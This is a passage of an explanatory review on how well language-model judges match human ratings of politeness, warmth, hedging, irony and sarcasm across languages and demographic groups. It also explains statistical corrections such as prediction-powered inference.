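Jeong and colleagues added the check after the models failed on this set of labels, so the gain could be smaller on new replies. The check also doesn't measure whether *hapsyo* suits the situation, and between close friends it might sound cold or mocking. Researchers could test for that by having a model judge and Korean readers rate the same sentence with different relationships between the speakers.

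### Warmth in Japanese emails

A language model can read a language well and still disagree with native speakers about a text's writer. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or declined a request. Native speakers had rewritten each email, keeping its content.

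In the study, 1,536 Japanese readers each rated the writer of one email from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. These formed three scales: fluency, status (qualities such as "competent") and solidarity (how approachable, trustworthy and considerate the writer seemed). Six models rated 145 pairs of emails on the same scales.

Readers gave learners lower scores than native writers on all three scales, by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for status and 0.49 for solidarity. The models also scored learners lower, but all had a smaller solidarity gap than the readers. The largest was 0.38, from the Japanese model PLaMo Prime 2.1. GPT-5.4's gaps were 0.95 for fluency and 0.62 for status, close to the readers', but only about 0.22 for solidarity.

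Poor reading probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's result, since it detected the learners' language nearly as strongly as people did. The models used a narrower range of scores than people, but that would shrink every gap, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4 matched people on status but not on solidarity. Orita and colleagues suggest that people judge warmth partly by whether they see the writer as an outsider, while models rely on the text.

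If that is right, a judge whose ratings matched the readers' more closely would be less fair to learners. The human ratings are good for predicting how Japanese readers will react to an email, but they are a poor measure of how considerate its writer is.

The models' ratings also varied with the learners' native language in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and scale. The human ratings showed no significant difference between native languages. But each person rated only one email, so differences between lenient and strict readers add noise that a single model's ratings don't have. A small difference could therefore be significant in a model's ratings and go undetected in the human ones. It would be better to compare the sizes of the differences than their significance.

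### The same answer in several languages

Researchers can test whether a model reads some languages poorly by keeping the content fixed and changing only the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models parallel material in 25 languages, covering question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained for multilingual use. Every answer the models judged was the dataset's reference answer, so an ideal judge would accept all of them in every language.

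Fu and Liu measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. They summarise the result as about 0.3, but the average over their 25 combinations of model and task is 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These values understate agreement between languages because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. Converting them back into the share of cases in which two languages get the same verdict reverses the order of the two OpenAI models on the question-answering dataset XQuAD.

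| Model | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |

Neither the rate of changed verdicts nor kappa is enough by itself to measure a judge's consistency across languages. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict less often than GPT-4o because it accepted nearly every answer. GPT-4o rejected more answers, but its rejections fell on the same questions across languages more often, which raises kappa.

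Even so, the differences between languages suggest that the models read some languages poorly. Their verdicts in Spanish and German agreed fairly well with those in English, but agreement was lower for low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, and Telugu was among the weakest. Neither a larger model nor Aya's multilingual training reliably helped. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) used the same measure on six other datasets and found kappas from 0.20 to 0.55 for its untrained judge. The judge's accuracy was only 49% to 74%, so many verdicts were wrong as well as inconsistent.

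This method does not carry over directly to pragmatic labels, because translation can change them. A correct answer to a sum stays correct in translation, but a polite English request may become curt or stiff in Japanese, depending on the forms the translator chooses. A judge that rates the two versions differently could therefore be right about both. To check, researchers would need native speakers to rate each version.

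Checking models' judgments against people's matters more in languages where the models are weaker, and research on those languages is scarce. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mentioned LLM judges. Only 33 used one to evaluate texts in a multilingual or low-resource setting, and one of these combined the verdicts of several judges. The survey left out studies that use models as annotators, so it doesn't cover most work on labelling sarcasm or politeness.

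### Hedged answers in English, Hindi, Hinglish and Bengali

Fixed content also makes it possible to test whether a hedge changes a judge's verdict. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, presented such a test at the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They took 320 factual questions and wrote short answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each answer came in a correct and an incorrect version, and each version came both plain and with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably":

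320 questions × 4 language varieties × 2 styles × 2 versions = 5,120 answers

A plain answer and its hedged counterpart form a minimal pair, differing in only one feature. The only judge, GPT-4o-mini, also received the question and a reference answer.

When GPT-4o-mini judged one answer at a time, hedging made no real difference. It accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten errors, seven of them because the researchers had used "Luna" as a wrong answer to a question about the Moon.

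In a second test, the judge compared two answers to the same question and chose the more correct one or declared a tie. Each row covers 1,280 comparisons.

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, plain incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, GPT-4o-mini chose the plain one over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, though a tie would have been the natural verdict. It did declare ties for most pairs in which both answers were incorrect. Hedging almost never led it to prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one, so Datta and Baitalik describe confidence as a tie-breaker.

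The preference held in every language variety, at 100% in English, Hinglish and Bengali and 98.75% in Hindi. But the questions were so easy for the judge that reading one variety less well would hardly have changed the results. The Hinglish answers were also single sentences built from templates. In conversation, people may switch languages for emphasis or as a joke, and the study doesn't test whether a judge understands such switches.

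Datta and Baitalik collected no human verdicts. People asked to pick the more correct answer might also prefer "Paris" to "I think it is Paris", so the result doesn't show that the judge differs from people.

The study measures the scores that a judge gives to hedged answers, not how well the judge recognises hedged criticism. The hedge in "I think it is Paris" expresses doubt about a fact, but someone who says "I think the slow movement was a little long" may have no doubt and be softening a criticism. GPT-4o-mini only had to judge whether an answer was right, not infer what a speaker felt.

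### When the test sentences are at fault

Datta and Baitalik's pilot study had pointed to a different conclusion. It used 80 answers to five questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of the 20 correct plain answers but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones. When the researchers read through the errors, they found that some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the templates, and the penalty disappeared in the full study. (The full study also had many more questions, so the rewriting may not account for the whole change.)

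When a model rejects an ambiguous sentence, researchers can mistake the rejection for poor comprehension of Hindi or a bias against hedges. They need native speakers to check the test material before they attribute the result to the model.

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) built PLUM, a corpus of 1,500 requests in English, Hindi and Spanish. A language model drafted requests in five categories of politeness and impoliteness, and annotators with native or near-native command of each language reviewed and revised every draft. The annotators also checked that the rude requests in Hindi and Spanish were plausible in those cultures and not just translations of English rudeness.

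The annotators agreed on the categories with an average kappa of 0.83. That is high, but agreement could be weaker in one of the three languages than the average suggests. Annotators can also agree on a category that doesn't fit Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness. Mehta and colleagues give "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" as an example of positive politeness, but under the theory this indirect request is more naturally classed as negative politeness, since it avoids imposing. A judge that followed Brown and Levinson's definitions could lose points on PLUM for a correct answer.

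### Three readers of Yoruba

Native speakers can understand a text equally well and still label it differently. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yoruba, a language with more than 50 million speakers, independently labelled the same 436 short texts. They marked 41%, 46% and 31% of the texts as sarcastic. All three agreed on 363 texts (83%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77.

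The disagreements were nearly all in one direction. The published totals imply that the annotator who marked the most texts as sarcastic marked 67 that the strictest annotator did not, while the strictest marked only two that the other did not. This suggests that the annotators required different amounts of evidence before calling a text sarcastic, since different understandings of the texts should have split the disagreements more evenly. Jimoh and colleagues reached the same conclusion after interviewing all three annotators, who recognised the same cues but set different thresholds.

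This affects how one should interpret a judge's recall. A judge that gave the same answers as the strictest annotator would find only about 75% of the texts that the majority labelled sarcastic, with at most two false alarms. A developer could easily attribute the missed quarter to poor comprehension, although those answers came from a native speaker with linguistic training.

A rating scale would help to distinguish a judge that is only strict from one that misreads the texts. If the judge rates sarcasm from 1 to 6, the developer can move the cutoff for calling a text sarcastic. A strict judge should find most of the sarcasm at a lower cutoff without many false alarms. A judge that misreads the texts will miss a lot of sarcasm or raise many false alarms wherever the cutoff is set.

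Yor-Sarc also suggests that labels in a low-resource language can be stable. Jimoh and colleagues cite kappas of 0.56 to 0.62 for English sarcasm and 0.75 for mixed-language text, all lower than the kappa for Yor-Sarc. The comparison is rough because kappa depends on the mix of texts. About 65% of the Yor-Sarc texts came from BBC News Yoruba, and edited news may contain many sentences that are obviously sincere.

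### Irony in nine languages

The Yoruba texts have only human labels. Multilingual tests of models on this kind of task date back to at least 2023, when *The Skipped Beat* introduced SPARROW, a benchmark covering irony, sarcasm and other social uses of language in 64 languages. The paper tested ChatGPT and other models that newer ones have since replaced.

MultiPICo, which Casola and colleagues released in 2024, is more useful for finding out why a judge disagrees with people, because it keeps every annotator's answer. It contains 18,778 posts from Reddit and Twitter, each with a reply, in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Annotators saw both messages and decided whether the reply was ironic. The corpus has 94,342 labels from 506 people and includes details such as their age and gender. Each reply has five labels on average, but *LeWiDi-2025 at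 NLPerspectives* reports a range of 2 to 21, so some soft labels are much more precise than others.

In the Italian part, 24 people labelled 1,000 replies, and the majority found 278 of them ironic. In *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures*, Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues (2025) asked six native speakers trained in linguistics how 200 of these replies conveyed irony. The speakers could choose one or more of eight categories, such as exaggeration, analogy or a sudden change of topic.

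The six linguists' average agreement was only 0.20 (Fleiss' kappa). It was highest for rhetorical questions, at 0.43, and below 0.1 for euphemism and paradox. Five of the six recognised the rhetorical question in "Grandpa! Already awake???", a reply to a post saying it was "not exactly" a good morning. The question marks presumably helped. When the text has no such marker, a model judge may disagree with the reference label about the rhetorical figure no more than another linguist would.

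Balestrucci and colleagues also trained four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, to classify figures of speech in Italian tweets. The models' answers on MultiPICo matched some demographic groups better than others. Among the linguists, those of the same generation tended to agree with one another and differ from the rest. But there were only six linguists, two from each of three generations. Six people can be split into pairs in 15 ways, so even the strongest possible pattern would arise by chance one time in 15.

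Other researchers have compared languages by translating one test into several. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) did this for irony and sarcasm in Basque, Catalan, Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, with small models that were given no labelled examples. Gemma 2 9B had an F1 score close to 0.49 in all five languages, but most models did worst in Basque. Some models nearly always answered "no", so their accuracy was misleadingly high.

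The study cites the similar scores across languages as evidence that the translations preserved the irony. But a model that is bad at recognising irony in every language would also get similar, low scores. Asking native speakers to label the translations would show whether the irony survived.

MultiPICo doesn't depend on translated jokes, but its posts and annotators differ between languages. If a judge scores lower in Hindi than in German, it might be worse at interpreting Hindi, or the Hindi replies might be more ambiguous. Because MultiPICo keeps each annotator's labels separate, a researcher can check by comparing, in each language, how well the judge agrees with individual annotators and how well the annotators agree with each other. If both kinds of agreement are lower in Hindi, unstable labels are a likely cause. If only the judge's agreement is lower, the problem lies with the judge.

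That comparison doesn't show whether the judge's errors came from misreading the words or from missing that Hindi speakers would find them ironic. To separate the two, the researcher could have the judge paraphrase the literal meaning of each reply and have Hindi speakers check the paraphrases. Errors on replies that the judge paraphrased correctly would suggest difficulty with Hindi conventions for irony, or with irony in general if the judge made similar errors in German.

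### Varieties of English

Varieties of one language share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so comparing them reduces the problem of poor reading. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports such a comparison from BESSTIE, a benchmark for sentiment and sarcasm. Models did worse on "outer-circle" English, as in India, than on "inner-circle" English, the varieties of countries such as Australia where most people speak it natively, and the gap was largest for sarcasm.

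Australia and India may differ in their conventions of sarcasm, but they also differ in slang, place names and politics, so a model may not know whom a joke is about. For *Nek Minit* (2025), native speakers of Australian and Indian English annotated sarcastic texts from BESSTIE, and the study then tested a prompt designed to make models consider the context before explaining the sarcasm. The study reports that the prompt helped models retrieve context that these texts required and the comparison dataset did not. This suggests that missing knowledge accounts for some of the difficulty. However, the study used only sarcastic texts, so a model that called everything sarcastic would have made no detection errors.

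In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected short social media conversations in five regional varieties of English and recruited annotators from the five corresponding countries to label them for irony. Such labels can help isolate each country's conventions if readers from different countries label the same conversation and also explain what it literally means. Suppose Indian and Australian readers give the same explanation, but only the Indian readers find the reply ironic. If a model gives the same label as the Australian readers, that label reflects Australian conventions rather than a misreading of the words.

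## Average politeness ratings and their correction

Many studies need only an average rating, not the right label for each remark. A company may want to know how polite its emails sound, or whether older readers find them more polite than younger readers do. Random errors largely cancel out in an average. But if a judge rates everything a little too high, its average will be too high no matter how many emails it rates. Researchers can estimate that error by comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings on a small set of emails, then subtract it from the average.

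### Emails from an imaginary colleague

Researchers need ratings that record who gave them to compare a judge with different groups of people. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes each annotator's age, gender, race and education. For its politeness task, 506 people read emails from the archive of Enron, an American energy company. They imagined that a colleague had sent each email and rated its politeness from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite). Each person rated about 50 emails, for a total of 25,042 ratings of 3,718 emails.

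Of these emails, 1,372 were originals, and the other 2,346 were versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite at work. The originals averaged 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. (Alpha is read like kappa but works for any number of raters.)

The annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. Every older age band rated the same emails higher than annotators aged 18 to 25 did, by 0.08 to 0.31 points. The difference was 0.29 points for those aged 25 to 29 but only 0.08 for those aged 30 to 34, so ratings did not rise steadily with age. People with a college degree gave ratings 0.15 points lower than people with only a high school diploma, and women's ratings were 0.04 points lower than men's.

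The smaller of these differences may be due to chance. Pei and Jurgens adjusted for differences between emails but not for how lenient or strict each rater was, and an age band contains only about 50 people. If raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two bands has a standard error of about 0.1, well above the published standard errors of around 0.03. A difference of 0.3 would still be convincing, but one of 0.08 would not.

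### Why more model labels do not help

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested whether models could estimate such averages separately for each group. They took 1,000 ratings from the politeness task and 1,000 from a POPQUORN task in which people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the same texts, each using three prompts.

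Mehrotra and colleagues mainly measured coverage. For each group, they used the model's ratings to calculate an average with a confidence interval, then checked whether the interval contained the average of the group's own ratings. A valid 95% interval should contain that average about 95% of the time, and they flagged coverage below 90%.

None of the 48 combinations of model, prompt and task came close. The best coverage was 0.73, and the median was 0.45 for politeness and 0.09 for offensiveness. The published values are all multiples of one eleventh, which fits the 11 demographic groups in each task. A coverage of 0.45 therefore means that the intervals were right for 5 of the 11 groups, and 0.09 means that they were right for only one. (The two middle values for politeness are 0.45 and 0.55, so the usual median would be 0.50.)

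Collecting more ratings from the model would make this worse. Suppose people would rate a set of emails 3.30 on average, but the model's ratings average 3.60 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Emails the judge rates | Width of the 95% interval | Chance that it contains 3.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.39 | 68% |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 15% |
| 400 | ±0.10 | Almost none |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | None in practice |

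With 25 emails, the interval is often wide enough to include the right answer by luck. As the number of emails grows, the interval narrows around 3.60, but the judge's bias of 0.30 stays the same. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from a limited number of emails, but not for bias in the ratings.

A small bias can therefore cause low coverage. With each model's best prompt, the average error for politeness ranged from 5.3 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b to 9.5 for Llama 3 8B. The cheaper model was sometimes better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 6.0 points and the larger, more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 by 8.2. For offensiveness, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error, 5.0 points, and Mistral Large 3 the largest, 34.1, although Mistral was among the best on politeness. A developer who has validated a judge on one of these labels can't assume it will work on the other.

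Mehrotra and colleagues define the target as a group's mean rating on a scale from 1 to 5, but they report these errors in percentage points and give base rates of 44% for politeness and 32% for offensiveness. The errors therefore probably refer to the share of ratings above some cutoff.

### GPT-5.2 and annotators over 50

GPT-5.2 did worst for annotators aged 50 and over. The table shows its results over 20 trials with a few-shot prompt of ten labelled examples. Errors are in percentage points.

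| Annotators' age | Politeness: coverage | Politeness: error | Offensiveness: coverage | Offensiveness: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 100% | 2.5 | 65% | 8.0 |
| 35–49 | 100% | 3.8 | 60% | 10.1 |
| 50 and over | 75% | 16.3 | 35% | 24.5 |

These figures cover three age groups, so they are not comparable with the medians above, which come from all 11 groups. The pattern for politeness also depends on the prompt. When the prompt contained only instructions, GPT-5.2's coverage was 90% for the oldest group and 80% for people aged 35 to 49.

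Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for the kinds of email behind the disagreements. They first identified words associated with disagreement, then used LLooM, a tool in which a language model groups texts into themes. In the comparison between GPT-5.2 and people, the most common themes were:

- requests for action, such as asking the reader to get in touch with comments (8 matches);
- sharing emotions, as in "Are you in love with him?" (6 matches);
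- judging the quality of something, such as a football team (4 matches);
- encouragement or support (3 matches);
- travel plans (2 matches).

The published percentages imply that this list comes from only about 29 texts. The list also doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 found the requests more or less polite than people did. Requests are common in work emails, so one can't tell whether they contributed to the disagreement without knowing how often the same themes appear in emails on which GPT-5.2 and people agreed.

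A second list, based on about 250 texts, compares annotators over 50 with younger ones. Its largest themes are requests for information (64 matches), hopeful remarks such as "Look forward to seeing you tomorrow" (45) and polite closings (23). The smallest theme is gratitude (9), and its example is a politely worded complaint from a colleague who would "appreciate" not being blamed for spills in someone else's cubicle. The tool meant to explain the disagreement seems to have mistaken this complaint for thanks, the kind of error described in earlier sections.

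People disagreed about this complaint too. All three annotators aged 18 to 24 rated it 1, while the others, who were between 30 and 64, gave it 3, 4 and 5. Mehrotra and colleagues chose their examples from emails that at least one person over 50 had rated 5, so every example was certain to have a high rating from an older reader. The split is therefore weak evidence that young readers notice the criticism while older ones take the courtesy as sincere.

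### Subtracting the judge's error

Prediction-powered inference corrects a model's average with a small number of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for machine-learning predictions in general, with examples from fields such as astronomy and ecology. For an average, the calculation is short:

corrected average = judge's average on all items − (judge's average on the shared items − people's average on the shared items)

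The shared items are a random sample that both people and the judge have rated. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 emails an average rating of 3.60, and people also rate a random 200 of those emails. On those 200, the judge's average is 3.55 and people's is 3.25, so the judge's ratings are 0.30 too high on average. The corrected average for all 10,000 emails is 3.60 − 0.30 = 3.30.

The researcher could instead ignore the judge and report the human average of 3.25. The judge is useful because it rated all 10,000 emails. Its ratings suggest that the 200 that people rated are slightly less polite than the rest (3.55 against 3.60), so the correction raises the human average by 0.05, to 3.30.

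The 95% confidence interval depends on two sources of uncertainty:

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / shared items + variance of the judge's ratings / all items)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.9 for the judge's errors on single emails, 1.0 for its ratings and 1.2 for people's ratings. The corrected average is then 3.30 ± 0.13. The 200 human ratings alone would give 3.25 ± 0.17, and a researcher without a judge would need about 350 human ratings to reach ± 0.13. Having the judge rate a million emails instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 emails that people also rated.

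The method makes no assumption that the judge is good, but a poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the errors in the example had a standard deviation of 1.3, the interval would be ±0.18, wider than with human ratings alone. A later version of the method, called PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge only as much weight as its ratings deserve:

corrected average = people's average on the shared items + weight × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the shared items)

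A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. For the poor judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.37, which narrows the interval to ±0.16.

For yes-or-no labels, there is an older correction that uses the judge's recall and false-alarm rate:

true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This is the equation from the Werewolf games, solved for the true share. In those games, a labelled share of 3% and a recall of 1 in 14 implied a true share of 42% if the judge raised no false alarms. With the 2.5% false-alarm rate from the feedback data, the estimate falls to 11%. It is unstable because the formula divides by the difference between the recall and the false-alarm rate, which are both small here. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered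 inference is more precise than this correction in large samples.

Both corrections still need human labels from a representative sample of the material. If people rate only short, easy emails, the judge's error on those may differ from its error on the rest, and the calculation would not reveal this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrected estimates and their intervals can be unstable when human labels are few.

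### More human labels where the model errs most

This instability matters mainly for small groups. If the 200 human ratings come from a random sample, a group that makes up 5% of the annotators contributes only about 10 ratings. In the example above, 9 shared ratings instead of 200 would give an interval of about ±0.59, which is too wide to show most differences between age groups.

Mehrotra and colleagues therefore directed more of the human ratings to the groups for which the model's errors were largest. They call the method perspective-driven inference, and it works as follows:

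1. The model rates every text.
2. The researchers collect 100 human ratings at random.
3. A second, much simpler model learns to predict the size of the language model's error from the annotator's demographic details.
4. The researchers collect another 100 ratings in three batches, favouring people for whom this model predicts large errors, and update the predictions after each batch.
5. In the final calculation, each rating counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

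The last step weights the ratings so that the deliberate imbalance doesn't distort the averages. A rating with a 40% chance of selection counts as 2.5 ratings, and one with a 20% chance counts as 5.

POPQUORN already contained all the human ratings, so the study simulated this process by hiding them and revealing 200 at a time. The table compares the adaptive method with ordinary prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of 200 ratings. The results are for politeness with GPT-5.2, averaged over 20 trials.

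| Annotators' age | Human ratings: random | Human ratings: adaptive | Coverage: random | Coverage: adaptive | Error: random | Error: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 106.8 | 105.0 | 100% | 90% | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| 35–49 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 100% | 95% | 2.49 | 4.58 |
| 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 85% | 95% | 13.63 | 11.23 |
| Average of the groups | | | 95% | 93% | 6.35 | 7.10 |

For people over 50, coverage rose from 85% to 95% and the error fell by 2.4 points. But the gain in coverage is a difference of only two trials, from 17 to 19 out of 20, and could easily be chance. The error fell about as much as one would expect from adding three ratings.

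Errors nearly doubled for the younger groups. Averaged over the three groups, the error rose slightly, from 6.35 to 7.10 points. This average gives the few people over 50 as much weight as each younger group. If every rating counted equally, the average error would rise from about 3.2 to 5.4 points.

The weighting in the last step is a likely cause of the younger groups' larger errors. When some ratings count much more than others, the average depends more on a few of them and becomes less stable. Mehrotra and colleagues mention this extra variance when they explain why the method can't help if the model's errors are the same for every group. Losing human ratings can't explain the larger errors, because each of the younger groups lost fewer than two.

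The figure of 9.2 also implies that only about 46 of the 1,000 politeness ratings came from people over 50, so the study can establish little about older readers. People over 50 make up more than 40% of American adults, and POPQUORN's annotators matched the US population in age. Each annotator rated about 50 emails, so all 46 ratings could have come from one person, and Mehrotra and colleagues do not report how many people gave them. They also measured coverage against the average of these ratings, so an interval that "covers" people over 50 contains that average, which may be far from the average among older Americans.

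The offensiveness results are based on more ratings from older people, about 108, and show a clearer benefit from correction. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-5.2's error for people over 50 was 24.5 points. Ordinary prediction-powered inference reduced it to 5.6, and the adaptive method to 5.2. Averaged over the age groups, the error was 14.2 points without correction, 3.9 with ordinary correction and 6.0 with the adaptive method. Nearly all of the benefit came from having human ratings at all.

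The study does not compare its adaptive method with a simpler design, in which the researcher decides in advance how many ratings to collect from each group. To learn what people over 50 think, for example, a researcher could recruit 60 of them and 60 from each younger group. This design needs no model of the errors, and everyone within a group has the same chance of selection, so no rating has to count for much more than another. The adaptive method would have to outperform this design to justify its complexity.

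The adaptive method probably helps most when a group is both small and unusually hard for the model. In simulations with 10,000 items, Mehrotra and colleagues found that the method differed most from random sampling when the smaller group made up less than 10% of the data and the model's error rate for it was more than 20 percentage points higher.

### Sarcasm, irony and hate speech

Such large differences between groups may be uncommon. Mehrotra and colleagues looked for them in three other datasets: the English part of the irony corpus MultiPICo, the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, and HS-Brexit, a set of tweets about Brexit that people labelled for hate speech. They drew 1,000 labels from each and compared them with labels from gpt-oss-120b.

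| Dataset | Model's error rate across groups |
|---|---|
| MultiPICo (irony) | 25–39% |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 23–39% |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 15–23% |

The study used three prompts to test whether the error rate differed by gender, age, ethnicity, nationality or membership of a targeted group. Running many tests produces some low p-values by chance, so the study applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The study counted 21 tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.002. The published table has 24, but this doesn't change the outcome. The lowest p-value was 0.031, so none of the differences was significant.

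This doesn't rule out real differences, because some groups were small. In the sarcasm corpus, the few-shot error rate was 38% for Black evaluators and between 23% and 30% for the other ethnic groups, but only 117 of the labels came from Black evaluators. The researchers tried the adaptive method on this corpus because the gap was the largest they had found. The method collected 31.7 labels from Black evaluators instead of 22.9, but the error for that group fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points, and the average error across the four ethnic groups rose from 8.6 to 9.5.

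Groups can also need different averages even when the model's error rate is the same for each. The HS-Brexit labels came from three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three other people, and one group labelled 5% of the tweets hateful while the other labelled 21%. Suppose a model labels 15% of the tweets hateful. Its estimate would be 10 percentage points too high for one group and 6 too low for the other, even if it disagreed with individual labels equally often in both. The researcher would then have no reason to collect extra labels from either group, but would still have to correct each group's average separately.

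The same distinction matters for a more reassuring result on POPQUORN. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness tasks and on two datasets of toxic comments. They estimated how likely each model was to give the same label as an annotator and found only small differences by annotators' gender, race and education, with all probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. The groups the models agreed with more also varied by dataset. The models agreed more with white annotators about politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

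Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. Their evidence supports this for agreement with individual labels, but they did not test age, which produced the largest differences in Mehrotra's study. They also counted any mismatch as a disagreement, regardless of its size or direction. A model that rates every email one point too high for one group and one point too low for another would get the same agreement score for both, although its average ratings would be wrong for both.

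### Choosing texts by the model's confidence

Researchers can also save human effort by choosing which texts people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues based this choice on the model's confidence. They asked GPT-4o whether a text was polite or impolite, and then how likely its answer was to be right. People were more likely to label a text if the stated confidence suggested that GPT-4o had made a mistake. As in the adaptive method above, each human label then counted in inverse proportion to the text's chance of selection.

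For politeness, Gligorić and colleagues used 5,480 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia that people had already labelled. They estimated how strongly hedges are associated with perceived politeness. This is a harder test for a judge than estimating an average, because a judge could label the right share of requests polite and still rate hedged requests as too polite, the error experts noticed in GPT-5-mini's scoring. Correcting the overall average would leave that error in place, so the researchers corrected the estimated effect of hedging instead.

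The table shows the results with 500 human labels and a target coverage of 90%. Effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model.

| Method | Coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels only | 52% | |
| GPT-4o and 500 randomly chosen human labels | 89% | About 416 |
| GPT-4o and 500 human labels chosen by confidence | 95% | About 650 |

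With random selection, adding GPT-4o's labels made the estimate less precise than the 500 human labels alone, because the method gave full weight to a poor judge. The confidence-based method changed both how texts were selected and how much weight GPT-4o received, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection.

GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.39), but higher agreement would not have guaranteed a better estimate. Gligorić and colleagues also studied news headlines about global warming, where GPT-4o's kappa was 0.57, the highest of their three settings. They estimated whether headlines that use words such as "proven" or "expert" are more likely to present global warming as a serious concern. With GPT-4o's labels alone, coverage was 0% and the estimated relationship was in the wrong direction. Kappa summarises agreement over all items,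 but this estimate depends on whether GPT-4o errs more often on headlines with those words than on headlines without them.

The intervals are valid even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. Adding random noise to the confidence scores for the headlines reduced the gain in precision, but coverage stayed near 90% or above. With inaccurate scores, people label texts that are less useful, but the weights still correct for how those texts were chosen.

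However, a model's confidence in its rating doesn't show which readers would disagree. GPT-4o might be confident that the complaint about the spills is polite, and most readers over 30 might agree, while those under 25 do not. Gligorić and colleagues treat the existing human label as correct, so their method would estimate the average view of whoever supplied the labels. To find the younger readers' view, a researcher would have to choose the annotators as well as the texts.

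## Comparing a judge with annotators who disagree

The corrections in the previous section all rely on human labels, but people often disagree about individual remarks. Suppose two people label the same remarks and agree on 70% of them. A judge that agrees with one of them on 70% of the remarks may be doing as well as a person could. But a judge that repeats a mistake neither person would make could also get the same score.

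### Why agreement on sarcasm looks so low

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) had 33 people, most of them with doctorates, rate 100 short English texts from 1 to 5. The set had 25 texts each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. In August 2024, seven models rated the same texts: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o also rated them with a second prompt that had it play three graders, for eight variants in total.

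The table shows Krippendorff's alpha within each group. The last two columns estimate how many points apart two raters typically were.

| Label | Alpha: people | Alpha: models | Typical gap: people | Typical gap: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

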